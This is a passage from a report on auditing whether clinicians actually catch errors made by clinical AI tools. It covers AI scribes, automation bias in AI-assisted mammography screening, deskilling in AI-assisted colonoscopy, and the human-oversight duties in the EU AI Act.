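Many hospitals already track total time in notes, but this figure can't replace a measure of reading time, because it falls both when a scribe saves a clinician typing and when she stops checking the drafts. Preston and colleagues add that the promise of saved time can itself pressure clinicians to check quickly. A hospital where time per note drops from six minutes to two should find out how much of those two minutes clinicians spend reading.

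As with claims, keeping a draft open for a long time is little proof that the clinician read it carefully. The second physician in the example had her note open for six minutes and missed the error.

### Comparing signed notes with recordings

To find out which errors remain after sign-off, an auditor needs the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits, including visits whose notes nobody edited. Before seeing either version of the note, a second clinician should listen to the recording and list the facts that matter for the patient's care. Otherwise, she could miss an omission in a fluent draft as easily as the first clinician could.

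She then compares her list with the draft to find its errors, and with the signed note to see which errors remain. The catch rate is the share of errors that were removed. The comparison also shows any correct statements that the first clinician changed to wrong ones.

A recording is an incomplete standard because it may not capture what the clinician saw during an examination or concluded afterwards. A statement in the signed note that nobody spoke aloud therefore isn't necessarily invented, and the auditor has to ask the clinician about it. Clinicians also leave out small talk and minor complaints on purpose, so the list should contain only facts that could affect care.

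Listening to visit recordings takes a long time. About a third of the rated drafts in the Davis pilot lost points for an error, so an auditor would need roughly 160 visits to find 50 such drafts. At 15 minutes per visit, that is 40 hours of recordings. If each of those drafts had one error, an estimated catch rate near one half would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Finding 50 drafts with a potentially serious error would take about 940 visits, or 235 hours. An auditor can save time by sampling more heavily from notes that clinicians signed faster than they could have read them, as long as she reports those results separately.

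The hospital also needs the recordings. O'Kane and colleagues note that products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. A hospital that wants to run this check therefore has to arrange before go-live to keep a sample for a limited time, and tell patients, which may make them less willing to agree. In one study in the review, 81.6 per cent of patients consented to a scribe after a brief explanation, compared with 55.3 per cent after a fuller one that covered data storage and the companies involved. If patients decline, visits about sensitive subjects may be missing from the sample.

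Replies to patients are easier to audit because the patient's message is already in the record. A hospital that keeps the AI draft with the reply can compare the message, draft and reply without recording anyone.

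## Mammography screening: separating the reader's contribution from the system's

A signed note combines the clinician's work and the AI scribe's in a single text. Breast cancer screening makes it easier to separate the clinician's contribution from the AI's, because many programmes have two radiologists judge every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) separately. Biopsies and later follow-up then show whose judgement was right.

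### Double reading and the places for AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes double reading in Germany. Two radiologists independently read each woman's four images. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which recalls the woman for further tests only if the suspicion persists. Of every 1,000 women in the study, the conferences recalled about 42. About ten had a biopsy and six had cancer. Readers therefore spend most of their day on normal scans, and programmes short of radiologists hope AI can take over some of that work.

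*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways to use AI: replacing one of the two radiologists, sorting scans by risk, or marking suspicious areas before the radiologist decides. The German study added a warning that appears only after a radiologist has called a highly suspicious scan normal. A programme can also keep both radiologists and add AI as a third reader. ReachMD's *AI as a Third Reader in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports a German study in which screening with AI as a third reader detected cancer in 0.75 per cent of women, compared with 0.68 per cent for double reading alone, but also had more recalls.

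The reviewer's task differs between these arrangements. When the AI marks the image, she sees its findings before forming her own opinion. When the AI sorts the scans, its score can determine how many people read each one, so a wrong low score may both reassure the remaining reader and remove the colleague who would have corrected her. Sorting also puts more cancers than usual in some reading lists, which may shift a radiologist's threshold for suspicion without her noticing. If the AI warns her only after she has called a scan normal, she has already recorded a first judgement.

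### Readers given wrong AI ratings

In an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

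| Reader's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, novices did almost as well as experts. When the suggestions were wrong, experts were more than twice as likely as novices to rate the case correctly, though they still got most of these cases wrong. A department that checked its readers only on cases where the AI was right would miss this difference. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment*, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested radiologists without AI. As in the Pakistan trial, the fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong may therefore partly reflect the loss of good advice.

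Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. So the readers could find most of these cancers on their own, but often overlooked them when they used the AI and it had not marked them. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these scans when using the AI.

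The set also contained 14 scans without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked. On these, the readers' specificity (the share of scans without cancer that they correctly cleared) rose from 21 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The marks may have helped because some carried low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal scan with marks scored at 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged this scan without AI, and two did with it.

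Both results also mean that readers recalled fewer women in the AI round. Everyone did the unaided round first, so a general shift towards fewer recalls could explain part of the lost sensitivity. It probably can't explain all of it, because recalls fell by 32 points for the cancers the AI had missed but by only 18 points for the scans it had wrongly marked.

The AI's marks can also help by guiding the search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Searching this way saves effort if the AI has marked the right place, but works badly for finding a tumour the AI missed.

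Showing radiologists the AI's rating only after they have made their own may not stop them from following its errors. In a simulation covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers shifted 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1 per cent of cases when they saw it before their own reading. When they saw it afterwards, they wrongly changed their rating to match it in 33.9 per cent. Both figures roughly halved when heatmaps showed where the AI had found something suspicious, but the heatmap session came last, so practice may have helped.

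Readers can also trust the AI too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of nearly 55,000 women, AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that, after consensus discussion, radiologists recalled 4.6 per cent of the women flagged only by the AI, but 14.2 per cent of those flagged by only one radiologist. Among the women recalled, cancer was more common in those flagged by the AI. This suggests under-reliance but does not prove it, because radiologists who recall only the women with the most convincing AI flags will find cancer in a larger share of them, even if they were right to dismiss the other flags.

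### Two large studies in routine screening

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* explains that the AI scored each scan for risk, sent it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious findings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports interim detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. About 90 per cent of scans in the AI group went to a single radiologist, and the reading workload fell by 44.3 per cent.

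*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* calls this a 12 per cent reduction, but the difference is between about 82 women and 93, and chance could easily produce it. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was worse by this measure, and found that it was not. Sensitivity with AI was higher than the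 control group's 73.8 per cent, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was larger but not randomised. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 461,818 women and chose scan by scan whether to use an AI viewer. The company Vara made the viewer, and some of its staff co-wrote the study. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers had used the viewer. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious scans as "normal" in its worklist.

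The radiologists chose which scans to read with AI, and this biased the comparison. Some read all the "normal" scans in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, which left proportionally more cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to scans that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. After the correction, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

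The uncorrected figures were 6.4 against 6.0 for detection and 44.5 against 38.4 for recalls, so the favourable result depends heavily on the correction. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, supports the correction, as it found a difference in detection of only 0.8 per cent. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive form that might never have harmed some of the women.

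Both radiologists still read every scan in PRAIM, so the study did not measure how much reading the AI could save. With the AI viewer, they spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7 per cent and detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group.

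### From a normal call to a confirmed cancer

PRAIM's warnings come in a fixed order that helps to separate the reader's work from the AI's. A radiologist reads a scan without any marks and calls it normal. If the AI rates the scan as highly suspicious, the viewer then shows an alert and outlines the area. She looks again and either keeps her call or changes it. If she changes it, the consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman, and further tests may confirm a cancer. The AI group produced these numbers:

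| Step | Scans |
|---|---|
| AI rates the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Reader has called it normal, so the warning appears | 2,233 |
| Reader accepts the warning and changes her call | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference recalls the woman | 541 |
| Tests confirm breast cancer | 204 |

In the last 204 cases, the radiologist called the scan normal before the warning and suspicious after it. The AI pointed out the finding, and people judged whether to act on it. Readers rejected 1,156 warnings, and the conference decided against recalling half of the women whose readers had changed their calls. Of the women recalled after an accepted warning, 38 per cent had cancer, compared with about 15 per cent of all women recalled in the AI group.

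The separation isn't perfect, because the worklist showed which scans the AI had tagged normal, so a radiologist could already see when it had not cleared a scan. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist may have flagged some of them independently. An auditor would need both radiologists' decisions on each scan to find out.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected in PRAIM were correct. The radiologists may have recognised a harmless shadow in some cases and dismissed an early cancer in others. The researchers plan to examine this after two to three years of follow-up.

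The warnings also test only whether the AI can correct the radiologist. An auditor who wants evidence that radiologists can correct the AI has to look at cancers they found in scans it had tagged normal. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 such cancers, or 0.13 per 1,000 tagged scans. Those in the control group, who reported without the AI viewer, found 25, or 0.23 per 1,000.

The tag may have made readers less watchful, but the numbers are small enough that chance could also explain that difference. Radiologists also chose which viewer to use, and some in the control group may have seen the tag before they switched. The AI group had slightly more recalls from tagged scans, 12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8, which doesn't fit with inattention. Nobody can calculate a catch rate for either group without knowing how many cancers in tagged scans went undetected.

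### What a good combined result leaves open

MASAI is good evidence that AI-supported screening works at least as well as standard double reading, and PRAIM points the same way. But good results for the combination do not show that the radiologist would catch the AI's errors. The share of cancers that a reader and an AI find together is:

combined sensitivity = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Here *a* is the share of cancers that the AI flags, *k* is the share of those flagged cancers that the reader recalls, and *c* is her catch rate for the cancers that the AI misses. Two very different readers can produce the same total, as these invented figures show:

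| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cancers she recalls (*k*) | 100% | 90% |
| AI-missed cancers she finds (*c*) | 20% | 50% |
| Combined sensitivity if the AI flags 75% of cancers | 80% | 80% |
| Combined sensitivity if the AI flags 50% of cancers | 60% | 70% |

Reader 1 accepts every correct AI flag but finds few other cancers, while Reader 2 rejects some correct flags but also searches for cancers herself. If the AI flags 75 per cent of cancers, a screening trial would find the same sensitivity for both readers. Their combined sensitivity with the AI differs only when the AI gets worse.

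To tell them apart, a study needs results for the AI alone, for the reader alone, and for both together on the scans where the AI was wrong. The AI's own results give *a* and show whether adding a person improves on the software. The reader's unaided results show whether she can find the cancers that the AI misses, and her results on the same scans with AI show whether she still does. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found 71 per cent of these cancers unaided and 39 per cent with AI. If the study had measured only the 39 per cent, the hospital might have concluded that the cancers were too hard to see.

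*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) came close to making all these comparisons. In Strasbourg, a commercial AI or one of five radiologists first marked the scans of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Another radiologist then saw the marks and could confirm, remove or add to them.

| Who read the scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
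|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| One radiologist alone | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| AI, then a radiologist | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| A radiologist, then another radiologist | 90.7% | 83.6% |

Radiologists who read after the AI raised specificity by eight percentage points but sensitivity by less than two. They dismissed many of the AI's false alarms but, on balance, caught few of the cancers it had missed. The AI and radiologist together performed no better overall than one radiologist working alone. The paper's abstract reports these combined figures as if they were the AI's own, which hides the radiologists' contribution.

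Radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from the AI as one from a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues found that this difference came mainly from false alarms, which makes it weaker evidence of healthy scepticism. Correction rates also varied by type of finding. Radiologists corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits but only 21 per cent of those about benign masses. The radiologists who read after the AI never read the same scans without a first opinion, so the study could not compare the two conditions.

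A screening service can get the AI's own results by running it on every scan without showing radiologists the output, as PRAIM did for its control group. Double reading can also provide an unaided comparison. For 152,970 women in PRAIM, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so an auditor could compare their decisions on the same scan, allowing for differences in skill.

Cases where the AI was wrong are much harder to collect. Across both groups in PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers in scans that the AI had tagged normal. At that rate, a typical site screening about 40,000 women over 20 months would have found four. A site that wants to test its own readers therefore needs a set enriched with known AI misses. However, two-thirds of the scans in the British test showed cancer, compared with about six in 1,000 in routine screening, and readers may search harder when they expect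 to find cancer.

### If patients do well, does it matter who found the cancer?

A woman with breast cancer needs it found, and she may not care whether a radiologist or an AI system finds it. Evidence from MASAI indicates that AI-supported screening serves her at least as well as double reading without AI. If a programme delayed using the AI until its radiologists had passed a test of whether they judge scans independently of it, some women could be diagnosed later. If PRAIM's calculation is right and detection would not fall with nobody reading the tagged scans, radiologists might help patients more by spending that time on other work.

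This is a strong argument for using a system that performs as it did in the trial, but performance can shift between settings and over time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a Google system that did well on past scans from Britain's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without affecting care, the incoming data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM and changed its AI models three times.

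*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after an update. If the AI in the invented example starts to miss half of all cancers, Reader 2 still finds half of the cancers it misses and Reader 1 finds a fifth. The problem would show up late in the programme's outcome figures, because interval cancers can take two years to appear.

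Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of scans that represents its own patients. This would probably detect a general decline sooner and more reliably than a busy radiologist could. But it would not help a woman whose tumour the AI misses while still performing well on average, and between tests the reader is the only check on her scan.

People have overestimated such a combination before, with older software. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms, and that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit. He concludes that hospitals should evaluate the clinician and the model together, which is the right test for deciding whether to use a system. But a hospital that also relies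 on the radiologist to protect patients when the AI fails needs to know how many of the AI's missed cancers she finds. It also needs to keep checking, since she may lose skill as she gets used to reading with the AI.

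## Colonoscopy: testing clinicians with the AI switched off

Clinicians who get used to working with AI may become worse at working without it. A department can check this by switching the AI off and measuring how well they perform. Much of the evidence from routine care comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a camera into the large bowel and inspects the lining for polyps as she withdraws the camera. She looks especially for adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer if she doesn't remove them.

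Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it. She also has to find any polyps the software misses.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which detection software raised the rate by about 20 per cent in relative terms. But the rate also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and older people. A clinic that starts seeing younger patients will record a lower rate even if its endoscopists are as good as before.

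### Unaided detection in four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had joined a trial of AI detection software. The centres introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, the trial assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, and the AI processor switched on or off automatically.

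The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software was introduced, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

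| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative fall of 21 per cent (interval roughly 6 to 34, calculated from the same counts). After adjustment for the patient's sex, age group and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (interval 11 to 47).

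In unaided examinations, the endoscopists found at least as many of the most dangerous growths after the software was introduced as before. They averaged 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and found six cancers before and eight after. They found too few of these growths to rule out a change.

### Whether the AI caused the fall

The trial assigned AI by date, so endoscopists could not save it for difficult patients unless someone moved an appointment. This randomisation makes the two groups in the second period comparable with each other, but it does not ensure that either is comparable with patients in the earlier period. *Augmentation or erosion* lists time trends, season and changes in the patients as possible explanations for the fall.

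The patients did change, with their median age falling from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rising from 38 to 45 per cent, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that greater use of sedation should also have raised detection, but in their data sedation had no clear relation to it. They adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over, which would miss a shift from patients in their seventies to those in their early sixties. They did not know the reason for the examination in more than a third of patients.

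The number of diagnostic examinations also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas than those seen earlier. It is less clear whether the endoscopists were busier, because the extra examinations partly replaced screening. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't rule out hurried examinations.

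The results on AI days make it more plausible that the mix of patients had changed. If the software had its usual effect and nothing else had changed, the detection rate with AI should have risen from 28.4 to about 34 per cent, but it was 25.3 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI was compensating for a decline in the endoscopists' performance. They add that trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if the endoscopists in them had become worse at unaided examinations. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, both the rate with AI and the rate without it would also have been lower than expected.

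Detection fell in all four centres, but it fell most in the centre that started highest, from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to drop back by itself. Without that centre, the fall is 4.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.6. Excluding the centre with the largest fall after seeing the results will always weaken the overall result, so this calculation doesn't refute the finding, but it shows how much the finding depends on one site.

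Even if the AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss natural change over time as an explanation because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much within a few months. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have searched less carefully after getting used to the software's help. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*.

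In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists may shift their effort from spotting polyps to exposing the whole bowel lining and judging what they find. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, three of the original researchers call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. Press coverage has been less cautious. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, introduces the subject by claiming that reliance on AI tools "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers".

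### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

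| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was clearly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 looks unlikely.

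The two studies tested different things, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced group's last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning over that time could hide a loss. Three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

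Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one Japanese hospital for three years. The hospital had installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its endoscopists, like the Polish ones, alternated between working with and without it. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the software. The improvement over three years could also have had other causes.

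A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists found larger adenomas significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. Another possibility is that sicker patients went to the rooms without AI, since endoscopists don't often miss a cancer completely. Either way, a department that only counts adenomas, regardless of size, could miss a change in the findings that matter most, larger adenomas and cancers.

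On the present evidence, a department shouldn't assume that AI has weakened its endoscopists, or that it hasn't.

### What unaided skill says about involvement

An endoscopist who can no longer find polyps by herself has little basis for disagreeing when the software marks nothing. She may have the time, authority and means to intervene, but she lacks the knowledge, so she adds little protection against polyps the software misses. A low detection rate without the AI is therefore evidence that she is not meaningfully involved, at least in finding polyps.

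A high detection rate with the AI off is weaker evidence that a clinician is really involved, because she may not use her skill when the AI is on. Many readers in the British mammography experiment did not use their search skills when they had the AI.

The detection rate is even weaker evidence of how well an endoscopist rejects false marks. Finding a polyp means searching a moving image, whereas rejecting a false mark means recognising that a spot the software has picked out is a fold of normal lining or a harmless polyp. A doctor whose attention wanders during a long search may still be good at rejecting false marks, and one who searches tirelessly may remove everything the software marks, just to be safe.

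*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that detection software increases the removal of polyps that cannot become cancer by about 11 to 39 per cent. Some of these removals are reasonable, because polyps can be hard to identify by eye. A department that wants to measure false overrides and missed errors on marked spots needs a separate test, such as recorded video with a known mix of true and false marks.

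### What aviation offers

Airlines faced this problem before medicine did. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues, a group of eye doctors and Lufthansa flight safety staff, describe how airlines encourage pilots to fly manually on routine flights when the workload is low or the weather is good. Pilots also train in simulators for 48 hours every three years under European rules. For medicine, Ong and colleagues propose a minimum amount of unaided practice, regular measurement of performance on cases without AI, simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced periods without AI.

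They write that skill loss from automation is predictable and that airlines can reverse it. However, the article is an opinion piece and gives no figures on how much manual flying keeps a pilot proficient, so a hospital can't use it to decide how many AI-free sessions clinicians need. Its main example, the 2013 Asiana Airlines crash in San Francisco, is only partly about manual skill. The pilots had set the automatic throttle wrongly and did not notice that the aircraft was losing speed, which is closer to a clinician missing an AI's error than to a pilot forgetting how to fly.

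Aviation practice also needs adapting before it can serve as a test. It makes sense for pilots to practise without automation in good weather, but if endoscopists switched the AI off only for easy patients, the department would overestimate their skill.

### Running the test at a stage review

The department has to measure the baseline before the AI goes live, because nobody can reconstruct it later. For each unaided examination, it should record the patient's age, sex and reason for referral, the quality of the bowel preparation, the inspection time, and the size and type of each growth. Once the AI is live, a computer should choose which sessions run without it, as in Poland, so that neither the endoscopist nor the booking staff can select the patients.

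The Polish study could not show whether endoscopists searched less well or patients had fewer adenomas. A department can do better by running the software during both the baseline and the AI-free sessions, logging its marks but hiding them from the endoscopist. If later patients have fewer adenomas, the software should also detect fewer. If its count holds steady while the endoscopist's falls, the endoscopist is probably missing more. The department has to use the same software version throughout, or run the recordings through one version afterwards.

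Patients in the AI-free sessions still get a standard colonoscopy, but it may miss adenomas that would have been found with AI. In an English trial described in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, endoscopists found adenomas in 56.6 per cent of patients when they used AI and 48.4 per cent when they did not. A department with similar results would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients for every 100 examined without AI. Most of the extra lesions found in such trials are small, and in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, endoscopists detected advanced adenomas at comparable rates with and without AI. In an exploratory analysis of that trial, the benefit was clearest in patients whose stool test had shown blood, so a department could keep the AI on for them.

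The department could also have a nurse watch the software's marks on a second screen and speak up once the endoscopist has moved past a marked spot. It would count only the growths the endoscopist found before the nurse's prompt. This protects the patient and shows which growths the endoscopist missed, although she may search less carefully if she knows the nurse will point out what she misses.

The department should then compare each clinician's results with her own earlier ones, because colleagues see different patients and start from different levels. With 100 unaided examinations in each period and a rate near 28 per cent, chance alone gives the difference a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, twice the fall reported in Poland. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, the department needs about 820 unaided examinations in each period. If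 one session in ten runs without AI, it will take about 8,200 examinations in total to collect 820 unaided ones.

A running total uses the data sooner. Okumura and colleagues used a method of this kind, called cumulative summation. In its simplest form:

running total = sum of (*x* − *p*)

Here *x* is 1 if the endoscopist found an adenoma and 0 if she didn't, and *p* is her baseline rate. The total stays near zero if she performs as before. If her rate drops from 28 to 22 per cent, the total falls by about six per 100 examinations and reaches −24 after 400. Chance alone would seldom move it more than 18 from zero over 400 examinations. Few endoscopists will do that many unaided examinations between reviews, so the department should use everyone's pooled results to judge moderate changes and individual totals only to spot large ones.

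Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with AI and performance without it as separate indicators. If only the unaided rate falls, the department can schedule more practice without AI and test again. If both rates fall, it should first check the silent log for a change in the patients, then look at inspection times.

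## What European, British and American rules require

European, British and American rules cover human review at length, but they mostly require manufacturers to make it possible and hospitals to appoint someone suitable to do it. They don't require hospitals to test it by planting errors or switching the AI off. Data protection law comes closest to requiring proof that the reviewer makes a difference.

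### What a manufacturer must build in

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. For the head-scan tool, the provider is the manufacturer and the deployer is the hospital. The Act's duties on human oversight apply only to systems that count as high-risk.

Article 14 covers the manufacturer. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

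- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

The manufacturer of the head-scan tool might supply a list of the images the tool handles badly, an on-screen warning about over-reliance, a button that deletes a false outline and a switch that turns off worklist reordering. An inspector could check all of these before any hospital bought the tool.

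The list covers knowledge and a practical way to intervene, which are two of the four conditions for meaningful involvement. It leaves out time, which a manufacturer can't guarantee. It requires only that reviewers can remain aware of automation bias, but a radiologist who knows about the bias may still miss a bleed that the tool didn't mark.

Article 14 can also be read more strictly. If a manufacturer's own tests show that most radiologists miss the tool's errors, it is hard to argue that people can "effectively" oversee it. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch and requires no test, so a manufacturer that never measured that share could still cite the features on the list as evidence of compliance.

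### What the hospital must arrange

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The table pairs the main ones with the evidence an inspector could ask to see.

| Hospital's duty | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system according to the manufacturer's instructions | Local procedures | Whether staff follow them on a busy night |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Names, training records, job descriptions, rosters | Whether these people catch errors |
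| Monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents | Monitoring reports, incident reports, decisions to suspend | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | The logs | Whether anyone read what was on the screen |

Even documenting oversight may be harder than hospitals expect. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations asked about their oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not what training or authority that person has.

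Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, list the events the system has to log: those that bear on risk, substantial changes, and those that help the manufacturer and the hospital monitor its operation. A log could meet these requirements without recording whether the radiologist scrolled through the scan. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for some stage reviews. A hospital that keeps logs for only six months and reviews the tool a year after go-live will have lost the first half of the record.

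How much monitoring the hospital must do depends heavily on the manufacturer, because Article 26 requires monitoring "on the basis of the instructions for use" and Article 14 allows the manufacturer to specify oversight measures for the hospital to carry out. If the instructions require a quarterly check of a random sample of accepted outputs, a hospital that skips it is in breach. But a hospital can comply without examining any radiologist's decisions if the instructions cover only outages and error messages. A hospital that wants regular testing should therefore try to get it into the instructions, or at least the contract, before it buys.

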